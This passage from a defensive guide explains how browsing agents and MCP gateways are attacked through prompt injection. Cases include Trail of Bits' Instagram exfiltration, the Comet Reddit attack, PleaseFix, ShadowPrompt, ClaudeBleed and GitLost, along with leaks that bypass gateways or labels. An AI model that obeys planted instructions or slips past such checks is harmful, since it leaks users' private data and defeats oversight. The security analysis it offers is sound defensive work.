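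In 2011, it was extremely difficult for a website to direct two browsers on the same computer. An agent that controls two profiles makes this easy, because it can read an attacker's instruction in the empty profile and then open the attacker's chosen address in the profile with the bank login. The separation works only if the agent that reads risky pages cannot switch to the user's ordinary profile.

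Chen and colleagues added both properties to Chromium for sites that chose to use them. They then used software to search a simplified model of the design for violations, and found two holes. In one, a bank page requested something from a hostile site, which redirected the request to a forbidden address at the bank. The browser allowed this because the request had started at the bank. The search also showed that neither property was sufficient alone against an attacker who had taken over the part of the browser that displays pages. After repairs, the software found no further violations in the cases it could cover.

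The researchers also studied which sites could list their entry points in advance, using more than a million links observed in 10,551 Firefox browsers. Wells Fargo and Capital One needed only a few entry points. It would have been hard to do this for Facebook and the New York Times, because people link to so many of their pages. An agent's user would likewise find it much easier to list the few addresses the agent needs at a bank than those it needs on a social network.

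Extra browsers use little memory, even when every site gets its own. With 12 sites open, a single profile used 729 MB. Giving each site its own browser raised the total to 1.83 GB, an increase of about 100 MB for each additional browser.

A separate browser profile does not stop an attack within one site, such as one Facebook page attacking another. Trail of Bits' Instagram attack is the equivalent for an agent, because the hostile message and the private contacts are on the same site behind the same login.

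### A same-origin rule for agents

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's context. Software would record the origin of every page and attachment the agent loads, counting each file as an origin of its own. The record then decides which requests the agent can make:

- If the context contains no origin, the agent can contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin.
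- If it contains several, the agent can't make any requests.

In symbols, if *O* is the set of origins in the context, the agent may send a request to origin *r* only when

*O* = ∅ or *O* = {*r*}

This closely resembles the rule of one repository per session, and it would stop the cross-site leak even in a logged-in profile. Once the malicious page had put one origin in the context, the software would refuse the request to the user's other service.

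The conversation could still leak. The rule would block Trail of Bits' version of this attack, in which the instructions were on GitHub and the data went to the attacker's server. But an attacker could put the instructions on that server too. The agent would then send the conversation to the only origin in its context, which the rule permits. The user's own messages have no origin, so the rule doesn't protect them.

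It also permits harmful actions within one site. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling data flow through browser agents, gives the example of a direct message that tells an agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile on the same social network, where both fields share one origin.

A simple price comparison shows the rule's drawback. Suppose the developer asks an agent to find the cheapest keyboard at shops A, B and C.

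| Step | Origins already in the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open shop A | None | Allowed |
| **Open shop B** | **A** | **Refused** |
| Open shop C | A | Refused |

The agent never gets beyond the first shop. Starting with a web search doesn't help. Trail of Bits treats search results as coming from several origins, so the agent couldn't open any of them. If the developer attaches all three shops' pages, the agent can compare the prices but can't open another page or put the keyboard in a basket. Even buying from shop A could fail if its checkout page is on a different host.

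Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible when well designed, but that claim is hard to accept for a task this common. An empty profile suits the task better because the agent can visit all three shops without exposing the developer's accounts, though a malicious product review could still give it a false price or extract the conversation. The rule is more useful in a profile with logged-in accounts, where a request to a second site can do real damage.

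Google chose a looser limit for Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of origins for each task, one that the agent can only read and one where it can also click and type. The agent could read all three shops but use the basket only at the cheapest. A separate component decides which origins the task needs, without seeing page content that might mislead it. That decision depends partly on a model's judgement, whereas Trail of Bits' rule only compares origins. Chrome's first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

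Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, instead asks the user for approval before the agent writes data from one origin to another. It tracks the data by labelling it with the origin it came from. In their tests it eliminated violations of the same-origin policy and added 2.07–5.79% to the running time. The agent could read all three shops without interruption, but the user would have to approve copying the keyboard's exact name from shop A into shop B's search box. *SPIDES* criticises SOPGuard for interrupting harmless transfers like this one while missing the recovery-email attack, which never leaves its origin.

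## Which browsing tasks need their own profile, and what can still go wrong?

An agent can compare keyboard prices in an empty browser profile, but it can't sort the user's email there unless the user logs in. The risk of a task depends on whether strangers can write what the agent will read, and on which accounts the profile is logged in to.

| | Nothing valuable logged in | A valuable account logged in |
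|---|---|---|
| **Strangers can write what the agent reads** | Open web research, reading a public forum | Triaging email |
| **Only the site's owner can write it** | Looking up an electricity company's prices | Paying the electricity bill |

Open research exposes the agent to the most hostile text, but an empty profile leaves an attacker little to steal apart from the conversation. Reading a public forum is no riskier, as long as the agent uses an empty profile there too. Willison describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that shows the risk of using a logged-in profile. When the user asked only for a summary of a Reddit thread, instructions in a post could make Comet find the user's email address, start an account recovery and take the resulting code from a logged-in Gmail session.

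Email triage is the most dangerous of these tasks, because anyone who knows the address can write to the agent. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension, one of five products affected by a class of vulnerability called PleaseFix. The user asked only for an inbox summary, but the attack leaked their Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents.

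Strangers can write very little on an electricity company's payment page, so the agent is more likely to make an ordinary mistake there, such as paying the wrong amount, than to be hijacked. But if the user says "find my latest bill and pay it", the agent starts in the inbox, where an attacker may have sent a fake bill. It is safer if the user finds the bill and the agent opens the payment page from a bookmark.

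Most pages contain text that their owner didn't write. Parker lists user reviews and embedded third-party content as places where attackers can hide instructions, and Google prioritizes social media posts and adverts when it tests Chrome's agent. Even a bank statement can contain a stranger's words, because the sender of a payment often writes its reference.

### One user's profiles

Suppose the developer wants help with research, an electronics forum and online shopping. The following arrangement gives the agent access only to accounts the developer could tolerate losing.

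| Profile | Logged in to | What the agent does there |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Researches, compares prices, reads public forums |
| Forum | A forum account registered to a spare email address | Collects replies and drafts posts |
| Shop | A shop account with no saved card | Fills the basket |
| Personal | Main email, bank, GitHub | Nothing |

If the agent reads a hostile forum reply in the forum profile, the attacker can misuse one forum account, but in the personal profile the same reply could give the attacker access to the developer's email, bank and code. The developer types in a card number at the shop's checkout without saving it, and pays bills in the personal profile without the agent. The main drawback of this arrangement is that the agent doesn't triage email.

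The developer clears the open profile after every task, but the forum and shop profiles have to keep their logins.

The agent also has to stay out of the personal profile. If it works through a browser extension, the developer can keep it out by installing the extension only in the other profiles. Codex, for example, needs the extension in any Chrome profile it uses, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

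### How separate accounts get joined again

Single sign-on can undo the separation between profiles. If the developer chooses "Sign in with Google" at the shop, the shop profile gets a Google login. The agent can then open Gmail, and can probably enter other sites that accept the same Google account. The developer can avoid this by signing in to the shop with a password and a spare email address.

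A password manager has a similar effect if the developer unlocks their usual vault in the forum profile, since the agent may then be able to log in to the bank. Vendors have tried to keep passwords away from the model, which matters because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents could read passwords that the browser displays as dots. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, 1Password can now fill in a login without the password entering Claude's context. Chrome's agent can't read stored passwords directly, and it asks the user before signing in with one. But a hijacked agent that is already logged in doesn't need the password, so it is safer to use a vault that contains only that profile's login.

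Browser sync can carry history as well as passwords into an agent's profile. The Codex extension requests permission to read browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. OpenAI warns that this history can include internal addresses and search terms, and that a malicious page could increase the risk of Codex copying them elsewhere. Codex prompts the user each time before using history. Leaving sync off in the agent's profiles keeps out history from other devices.

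A browsing agent can spend money through an otherwise harmless shop account if a card is saved. The card may be saved in the browser or in the account, so the developer has to check both.

Services connected to the agent's own account can also bypass the separation between browser profiles. Anthropic advertises in *Claude in Chrome* that the side panel includes all the connectors (links to outside services) that the user has already set up. A developer who has connected Gmail to Claude could therefore open the panel in an empty profile and still give the agent access to the mailbox. OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on the company's servers, can also combine web pages with connected apps. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tracking a package with information from the user's email and a public tracking page. For open browsing, the developer should disconnect such services or use a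 separate account with the agent's vendor.

### What vendors offer now

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode for its Atlas browser. In this mode, the agent used no existing cookies and wasn't logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. In March 2026 Atlas also gained a separate browser profile for each ChatGPT account. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, so advice to use its logged-out mode is out of date.

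One replacement is the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, it doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, but it supports sign-in, autofill and password management. It therefore starts out separate, but each login makes it less isolated.

At its launch in July, ChatGPT's cloud browser opened only public pages and refused all credentials. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that the browser has accepted logins since 25 August. The user types the password into a form the model can't see, but the session cookie stays in the cloud browser until it expires or the user clears it in ChatGPT's settings. The login also works across devices. A reviewer who signed in to two sites on an iPhone could then use them from a Mac, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT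 Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

The table compares the main options as of late 2026.

| Product | Starts with the user's logins? | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Before financial sites and some high-risk actions |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Before banking and medical sites, stored-password logins, purchases and messages |
| Codex Chrome extension | Yes | Before each new site and each use of history |
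| ChatGPT built-in browser | No | Before each new site |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | No | Before each new site, and before bookings and payments |
| Brave AI browsing | No | When a second model flags an action |

Of these vendors, only Brave requires a separate profile. Turning on AI browsing creates a new profile, and the agent can't work outside it. The feature has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, though users still have to enable it through an experimental setting. The profile remains after the user closes its window, so they have to clear it separately.

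OpenAI's products ask permission for each site by default, but Brave decided against this because users learn to ignore warnings after repeated prompts with little information. A site prompt can help when a forum post sends the agent to the user's email, because the request looks out of place, but it can't help when the attack is on a site the task needs, since the user has already approved that site.

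Google lets Chrome's agent work in the user's own profile but limits which origins it can access. To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome also checks that any address the model generates is already known and public. An email task still needs access to the email site, so an attacker can use whatever that site allows.

Anthropic recommends using Claude in Chrome in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts with sensitive company data. But its product page suggests having Claude sort files in Google Drive, read email threads before meetings and log sales calls in Salesforce. Many users couldn't do those tasks while following the safety advice.

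Anthropic has also added a built-in browser to Claude, and new users get it by default. People who already used Claude in Chrome stay in Chrome, with their existing logins, until they change a setting.

### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the company's latest results, from a test using attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Without additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5.

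Anthropic then added probes that scan web content for injections before Claude acts on it, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. With both switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in situations Anthropic judged low severity. The probes available in November 2025 lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Most of the progress since then seems to have come from the newer model and the action classifier, though Anthropic has also improved the probes.

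Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it ran or how many attempts it allowed in each situation, so the zeros are hard to interpret. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A reported rate of 0.3% requires at least 286 attacks, because one success in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Opus 5 also faced 286 attacks, its true rate could be as high as about 1%. A larger test with no successes would lower that limit, but an attacker who adapts to the defences could do better than any fixed set of attacks.

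Other published figures are less useful. Anthropic's safety page gives a rate below 0.08% for the older Opus 4.8, based on an internal test that combines known techniques. It again omits the number of attempts. Borah still used a rate of 11.2% in September 2026, but that figure comes from the 2025 pilot. Parker describes Google's automated attacks on Chrome's agent but gives no success rate.

All these tests measure whether hostile web content can mislead the model. They don't cover flaws in the software around it, and Borah describes two such flaws in Claude's extension. With ShadowPrompt, disclosed in March 2026, any website could send Claude a prompt as if the user had typed it. Training the model to distrust web pages offers little protection when the text appears to come from the user. ClaudeBleed, disclosed in May, let another Chrome extension, even one with no declared permissions,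 give Claude commands. Researchers got around Anthropic's first fix within a day, though Borah says both bugs are now closed.

A separate profile would have helped in both cases. An attacker using ShadowPrompt would have had no accounts to misuse in a logged-out profile, and ClaudeBleed couldn't have started in a profile with no other extensions.

### When the attack is inside the account

Suppose the developer creates one more profile for email triage and logs in only to the mailbox. An attacker sends a message with instructions to find the latest invoice and reply with a copy. The agent opens the message because its task is to sort new mail, then finds the invoice and sends it to the attacker. Every step happens in the one account the task requires, so the separate profile does not prevent the attack.

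Trail of Bits carried out an attack like this on Instagram. The firm sent a user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in the malicious message and collected contact names or fragments of other messages. It could send them out by opening an address the attacker controlled or, if it had a tool for using the page, by writing in the Instagram chat. A list of allowed websites can't block the chat route without blocking Instagram. The same kind of attack can work on any site that shows other people's text, including Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub.

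Blocking unfamiliar addresses doesn't stop every leak either. Trail of Bits also leaked data through Google Search by having the agent search for the data together with very rare words. The attacker could then find the query in Google's Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that involve their pages.

Giving the agent an account that holds less data limits what such an attack can take. The developer could have newsletters and receipts forwarded to a second mailbox and let the agent sort only that one. A hijacked agent could then leak receipts, but not messages from the bank or password-reset links. The second mailbox should belong to a separate account. If PleaseFix had hit a profile logged in only to the user's main Google account, it would still have exposed Drive, which uses the same login as Gmail. An attacker who can read the main mailbox may also be able to reset the passwords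 for Slack and X.

Asking the user to confirm before sending an email can catch the reply with the invoice, if they see the recipient and the full text. Trail of Bits expects people to accept long documents without reading them properly, but thinks review works better for short content, so it suits a brief email. Review works less well if the attacker gets the agent to add one private figure to a reply the user expected to send.

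The confirmation also has to appear at the right moment and in a place an attacker can't control. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide when to ask about banking sites. For messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and compares this check to Google's other classifiers, which can miss cases. In the ClaudeBleed attack, the malicious extension repeatedly sent approvals until Claude's extension accepted them, so the user never made a decision.

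Read-only access prevents the agent from replying, but a website login rarely offers it. Some email services can issue an access token that permits reading but not sending, and the agent uses this token through a connector instead of a browser. OpenAI recommends a connected app over its cloud browser whenever the app can do the job, though the developer still has to check what the app is allowed to do.

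A read-only session should have no browser or other way to contact outside servers, since the agent could otherwise leak the invoice by requesting a web address that contains its text. The agent could still tell the developer which messages need an answer, but it couldn't archive or label them. The developer would also have to be wary of any link in its summary.

### What isolation costs

Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards, old business systems and suppliers' portals that have no other connection to Claude. An agent without logins can't use them. Trail of Bits concedes that isolation removes much of the convenience that makes these browsers attractive. It suggests asking users to log in again inside the isolated browser when a task needs an account.

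MacStories' reviewer found that signing in to a cloud browser can be tiresome. It didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and others froze or showed no login panel. The reviewer had more success on an iPhone, and thought it was "fantastic" to have an agent collect and analyse data from logged-in sites once it worked. If isolated browsers remain this awkward, many people will probably use an agent in their everyday profile instead.

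Others argue that filters and confirmations aren't enough to justify giving an agent logged-in accounts. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, strongly expected that agentic browser extensions were "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build them safely. When Atlas came out, he complained that its main defence seemed to be the user watching everything the agent did. That complaint is weaker against products that now check each action automatically, and attack rates have fallen a lot since he wrote. Brave's argument holds up better. Brave also uses filters, but it expects them to fail sometimes and keeps the user's accounts elsewhere to limit the damage. ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed support Brave's argument, since neither depended on hostile web content getting past the model's training.

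The case for isolation is strong for open research, public forums and filling a shopping basket, because the agent doesn't need the user's main accounts. It is less settled for email and work systems, where private data and strangers' text are often in the same account. A company that wants an agent to update Salesforce has to rely partly on filters and confirmations, but it can still give the agent its own Salesforce account, with access only to the records it needs and no permission to export or delete them.

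## What can a gateway enforce between servers that separate workspaces cannot?

A restricted Salesforce account limits what an agent can do in Salesforce, but not what it does with a customer's record after reading it. If the same session also has access to email, the agent can read the record with one permitted call and send it to a stranger with another.

The pacman session has this gap as soon as the developer adds a second service. Suppose some people report bugs by email, so the developer connects a mailbox to the session. A stranger then posts an issue with instructions to find the latest message from the developer's accountant and quote it in a reply. A hijacked agent needs three calls:

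| Call | MCP server | Why the existing limits allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | GitHub | The token covers pacman |
| Search the mailbox | Email | The developer connected the mailbox |
| Post a comment | GitHub | The token covers pacman |

A gateway can block this attack because it is a proxy between the agent and all its MCP servers. It receives both GitHub calls and the email search, so it can refuse the comment because of what the agent read earlier. The GitHub and email servers can't do this because neither has a record of calls to the other. The container doesn't help because the attack needs no local file, and Invariant's rule doesn't help because both GitHub calls name pacman.

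### One call through a gateway

GitHub runs a gateway of this kind for Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the guide to the gateway's code, describes its main parts. When an agent asks for pacman's open issues, the call passes through roughly these steps:

1. **Identify the session.** The agent sends the call with an API key, and the gateway looks up the labels it holds for that agent. A label is a mark that records how trustworthy data is or who may read it.
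2. **Check the call.** The gateway compares the request with the repositories the session may use. If the call would write something, the gateway also compares labels.
3. **Forward the call.** The GitHub server, which runs in its own container, sends the request to GitHub with the access token.
4. **Label the result.** A component called a guard labels each issue in the reply, and the gateway removes any that the session may not read.
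5. **Update the session's labels.** In some modes, the gateway changes the labels to reflect what the agent has just read.

The agent never holds the MCP servers' credentials. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, only the gateway has access to them, and a separate proxy holds the key for the model. An attacker who takes over the agent can still misuse the servers' credentials, but only through calls that the gateway checks.

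Mistakes in the first step can undo the others. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation, the gateway can create default labels for an agent it has no record of, so a hijacked agent that could reconnect under a new identity might lose its history and look clean again. The identity should come from something the agent can't change. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* gives sessions a default lifetime of six hours, so anyone running longer tasks should check that the labels survive a timeout.

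### Rules that ignore most of the session's history

The simplest gateway rules are fixed lists of allowed calls. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives an example in which an agent can read issues and search code but can't delete a repository. Such a list limits the damage an agent can do, but it would allow all three calls in the mailbox attack, because the developer wants the agent to read issues, search the mailbox and post comments.

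Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) shows how to enforce Invariant's rule with an interceptor, a script that the gateway runs before each GitHub call. The script saves the name of the first repository in a file and blocks later calls to any other repository. In Docker's published test, it allowed a call to a public repository and blocked the next call, which was to a private one.

That confirms that the comparison works, but two prepared calls are little evidence that it would stop a model looking for a way around it. Docker calls the policy "bulletproof", yet the mailbox attack would get past it because the agent never names a second repository. Docker's example also lets several agents connect to one gateway. If the script keeps one file for all of them, the first agent's choice of repository would apply to every agent, so each session needs its own record.

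Docker's current product has more general rules. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, a company's administrators can decide which servers developers may register and which calls agents may make. The gateway permits everything unless enforcement is on for the user, in which case it refuses anything that no rule permits.

These rules can limit access to read-only tools, but each server declares which of its tools are read-only, and Docker treats the declaration as advisory. A malicious server could label an email-sending tool as read-only.

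Administrators can also require confirmation for some calls. The gateway sends the confirmation request to the same program that made the call, and Docker warns that an autonomous agent program can answer it without involving a person. The request identifies the server or tool and the reason for confirmation, but doesn't include the call's arguments. A developer asked to approve a comment on pacman would therefore not see that the comment contains the accountant's message.

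A gateway or server can also inspect the content of calls. GitHub (2025) added a scanner to its MCP server that checks calls involving public repositories for credentials, in both what the agent reads and what it writes. The scanner should catch an access token in a pull request but not an accountant's letter, because the letter contains nothing that looks like a key.

### The two flow rules

Information-flow control records what kinds of data a session has read and uses that record to decide where the session may write. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the version that GitHub's gateway uses. Every piece of data and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label shows where private data came from, and the integrity label shows how far to trust it.

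Let *S* be a secrecy label and *I* an integrity label. An agent *a* may read a resource *r* only if

*S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊇ *I*(*a*)

and may write to it only if

*S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*r*) and *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*)

An agent can read data only if it has clearance for every secrecy tag on the data and the data meets the agent's minimum integrity, or trustworthiness. It can write to a destination only if the destination carries every secrecy tag the agent has, which keeps private data from moving to a place with wider access. The destination must also require no more integrity than the agent has, so an agent that has read a stranger's text can't change trusted code.

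Suppose a stranger's issue on pacman tells the agent to copy the README of the private billing repository into a comment. The issue has no tags at all, and neither does the public comment thread. The README has the secrecy tag "billing" and the integrity tag "approved". The result depends on the labels the session starts with:

| The session's labels | Read the stranger's issue | Read billing's README | Comment on pacman |
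|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance, no minimum integrity | Allowed | **Refused** | Allowed |
| Clearance for billing, no minimum integrity | Allowed | Allowed | **Refused** |
| Clearance for billing, minimum "approved" | **Refused** | Allowed | **Refused** |

The theft requires all three steps, and at least one fails in each row. But someone has to choose the labels in advance, which is no more convenient than choosing which repositories a token can access.

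The gateway's code also has a mode in which the labels change as the agent reads. After each read, it updates them as follows:

*S*(*a*) becomes *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*r*), and *I*(*a*) becomes *I*(*a*) ∩ *I*(*r*)

The session collects the secrecy tags of everything it reads and keeps only the integrity tags that all of it shares. Writes that break the rules still fail. Here is the same attack in this mode, with a session that starts with the "approved" tag:

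| Step | Secrecy afterwards | Integrity afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a maintainer's comment | None | Approved | Allowed |
| Read the stranger's issue | None | None | Allowed |
| Read billing's README | Billing | None | Allowed |
| **Comment on pacman** | Billing | None | **Refused** |

The flow rules avoid the weakness that GitLost exposed in Invariant's rule because they don't depend on the order of the reads. Reading the private README at any point before the public comment would add the README's tag, which would make the comment fail.

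The check doesn't depend on the wording of the comment either, because a secrecy tag applies to everything the session writes after reading a key, including the disguised versions that got past Commey's scanner. The tag would also cover the indirect disclosures in *AgentTell* if the event registration went through the gateway.

### The reply to Marco

Information-flow control can also stop a leak that involves no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent might helpfully include the figures in its reply to him.

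Microsoft labels each email with the people who may read it. Text based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without review. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the calculation would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the agent could reply to him on its own. Microsoft's sets shrink as the agent reads more, while GitHub's secrecy sets grow, but both express the same restriction. A GitHub tag adds a condition that readers have to meet, so more tags mean fewer possible readers.

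The same calculation catches the invoice attack that a separate browser profile could not prevent. The attacker's email has the readers {user, attacker}, and the invoice has {user, supplier}. Once the agent has read both, the user is the only reader they have in common, so a reply to the attacker needs review. Reader labels can do this because they distinguish between messages in the same account. This works only if the agent uses the mailbox through an MCP server. If it opens Gmail in a logged-in browser, the gateway receives neither the emails nor the reply.

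The policy still has to use the labels correctly. Microsoft's example policy for posting in Teams, its workplace chat service, allows a message if everything in the agent's context is trusted or if every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise it asks the user. This keeps an outside attacker from triggering a leak, but it doesn't stop an accidental one. If the gateway counted Priya's and Marco's emails as trusted, a policy of this form would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. To catch that leak, the policy has to check the readers even when the context is trusted.

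### What GitHub's gateway enforces

GitHub applies the integrity rule to what agents read. The guard gives each item a level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has accepted it:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
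| None | Content by users with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Content by users the team has blocked |

A workflow sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it before the model receives the reply. In public repositories, the minimum is "approved" unless the team changes it. GitHub sets no minimum in private repositories.

The default would hide the pacman attacker's issue, along with every genuine bug report from a newcomer. Maintainers can let an issue through by labeling it. A newer option lets them approve it with an emoji reaction, by default a thumbs-up or heart. Maintainers also use a thumbs-up to thank people, so they can easily approve an issue by accident. A team that turns this option on should choose a reaction it uses for nothing else, and check whether an issue stays approved after its author edits it.

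GitHub's handling of secrecy has been weaker. GitHub Next says that the gateway tracked data from private repositories but did not yet prevent leaks to unauthorised destinations, so integrity filtering couldn't stop leaks between repositories. The code guide from April 2026 helps to explain this. When an agent wants to post a comment, it calls an output server, and the gateway checks the session's secrecy tags against a list that the server accepts. GitHub derives that list from the repositories the agent may read:

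| The agent may read | The output server accepts |
|---|---|
| One named repository | Private data from that repository |
| Every repository of one owner | Private data from that owner |
| All repositories | Data with any tag |

The list doesn't account for who can read the output. If a workflow comments on public pacman issues and is also allowed to read billing, the output server accepts data from billing and passes it on for publication. This is close to the setup Levi exploited in GitLost. The last row of the table shows what happens when a team leaves the repository setting at its default.

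The output server holds the comment until the agent has finished. Software then filters the text and removes any secrets it recognises, and a second model looks for leaked credentials, malicious patches and policy breaches. A separate job with write permission posts the comment only after these checks. A private README could easily pass them, because it may contain no credentials or code.

GitHub seems to have started closing this gap within a week of GitLost. An unofficial copy of a GitHub pull request shows developers adding a setting called `private-to-public-flows`, and they seem to have merged the main change on 12 July 2026. A follow-up makes strict mode reject the value "allow" but accept a list of exceptions. The names suggest that the gateway now checks whether a destination is public, though a pull request is weaker evidence than a tested release.

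Teams can check this by giving a test workflow access to a harmless private repository and asking it to quote the README in a public issue. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Vijendra Malhotra advises treating anything an agent can read in private repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public", which is sound advice until the workflow fails to post the quote. The simplest protection is to limit what the agent can read. GitHub's guide to these tools lists the value "current" for the repository setting, which restricts the agent to the repository where the workflow runs.

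### Microsoft's prototypes and servers without labels

Labels are useful only if something attaches them, and Microsoft's 2026 prototypes do this in several places. Microsoft worked with GitHub to extend GitHub's MCP server, which can now mark content from public repositories as "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones as "private" and "trusted". Users must turn this on by adding a header to the server's configuration.

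On the agent's side, GitHub Copilot CLI has an experimental mode that combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks them before selected GitHub calls. It doesn't yet cover all tools or other MCP servers. Microsoft has also added labels to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers can choose whether a forbidden call fails or goes to a person for review.

Most MCP servers attach no labels, so Microsoft released an open-source gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that works out the labels, and choose or write a policy. That is a lot of work for a server with dozens of tools, and a mistake in one function could mark private data as public.

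Microsoft suggests a cheaper method based on the descriptions that servers already give of their tools. The gateway could apply these rules:

| Tool, as its server describes it | Rule |
|---|---|
| Only reads, and only from a closed system | Always allow |
| Only reads, but contacts the outside world | Allow if everything in the request is public |
| Can destroy data | Ask the user |

A web search belongs in the second row because it sends the search terms to another company, even though it changes nothing. The rule would therefore stop an agent from searching for a phrase from a private email. Trail of Bits' leak through Google Search shows the risk of allowing such searches.

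The gateway could also label results from outside-facing tools as untrusted and results from tools that need a login as private. But these labels, like Docker's read-only rules, depend on the server's developers being honest. They suit a well-known server whose developers haven't had time to write labels, but not a server written by a stranger.

Microsoft and GitHub both assume that everything in a private repository is trustworthy, but someone can paste a customer's email into a private issue. Microsoft's policy for GitHub blocks an agent from posting publicly if it has read both untrusted and private data. If the pasted email contains malicious text, the session still counts as trusted and private, so the policy doesn't apply. GitHub's write rule, if fully enforced, would still block the post because it treats secrecy separately from trust.

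Microsoft says its earlier research showed that information-flow control can reduce the need for human review, and GitHub Next cites Microsoft's FIDES project as a similar approach. But neither company's post gives the share of attacks its new system stopped or the share of ordinary tasks that failed. The argument for the flow rules is still strong, since persuasive text can't change the result of a set comparison. It is much less certain how often the rules would interrupt a developer's normal work.

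### Traffic that goes round the gateway

An MCP gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. An agent with a shell can bypass the gateway by posting a comment with a logged-in `gh` client, or by using `curl` with a token the attacker supplied.

GitHub handles this by running the agent in a container that holds no GitHub token. The container can reach the network only through a firewall that allows only listed addresses, including the gateway's. On a developer's laptop, the gateway needs a similar sandbox and egress control. Without them, the flow rules restrict the agent only when it uses its MCP tools.

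GitHub's gateway can also check commands from `gh` by acting as a web proxy. It recognises about 25 REST URL patterns, as well as GraphQL queries, and applies the same labels. GitHub's REST API has far more than 25 URL patterns, so it is worth confirming that the proxy refuses requests it doesn't recognise.

Workflows use a similar proxy for set-up steps that run before the agent starts. According to GitHub, that proxy applies the minimum integrity level and the list of repositories, but not the list of blocked users. If a team sets the minimum to "none" and blocks one abusive account, a set-up step that saves all open issues to a file would still save that account's text, and the agent could read it.

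The issue that triggers a workflow also takes a different route. GitHub disables mentions in its text, converts HTML tags and removes links to unapproved sites, but leaves instructions in plain English. A workflow that responds to public issues should therefore start with the triggering issue's integrity label rather than a clean one.

Files can carry data past the labels too. Within one session, the "billing" tag remains even if the agent saves billing's README to a file and reads it back. But if the file is still there when a new session starts, the new agent can read it through the shell without getting a tag, then post it on pacman. Brewer and Nash's restriction on writing was meant to prevent this kind of indirect leak. Deleting the workspace after each session prevents it here.

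### When a label covers too much

Labels that apply to a whole session tend to become more restrictive as the agent works. Suppose Alex has ten unanswered emails from ten different people. Once the agent has read any two, Alex is the only permitted reader. If the agent reads all ten before replying, every reply needs review. If it reads and answers them one at a time in the same session, only the first reply can go out without review.

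Most of those reviews would be pointless, since a reply to one person usually contains nothing from the other emails. The gateway can't detect this because it tracks only what the agent has read, not which parts it used. Alex would probably read the replies less and less carefully, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

Separate sessions solve this more neatly than finer labels do. If each email gets its own session, the agent can answer all ten people without any review, because no session contains two emails. An ordinary program would have to assign the emails to sessions, since an agent that lists the inbox may already have read something from each of them. Microsoft hopes to reduce the problem by labeling individual parts of a tool's result, so that the agent can use the harmless parts without taking on the restrictions of the rest.

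The choice of labels matters just as much for code. The one-repository rule forbids all 105 pairs of the developer's repositories. For each set of labels, the table shows what an agent could do after reading both repositories in a pair if the gateway fully enforced those labels.

| Pair | Number of pairs | A secrecy tag for each private repository | Microsoft's public and private labels |
|---|---|---|---|
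| Two public repositories | 3 | Comment on either | Post in either |
| A public and a private one | 36 | Write only to the private one, and only if it has read no strangers' text | Write to the private one, but post nothing publicly |
| Two private repositories | 66 | **Write to neither** | Write to either |

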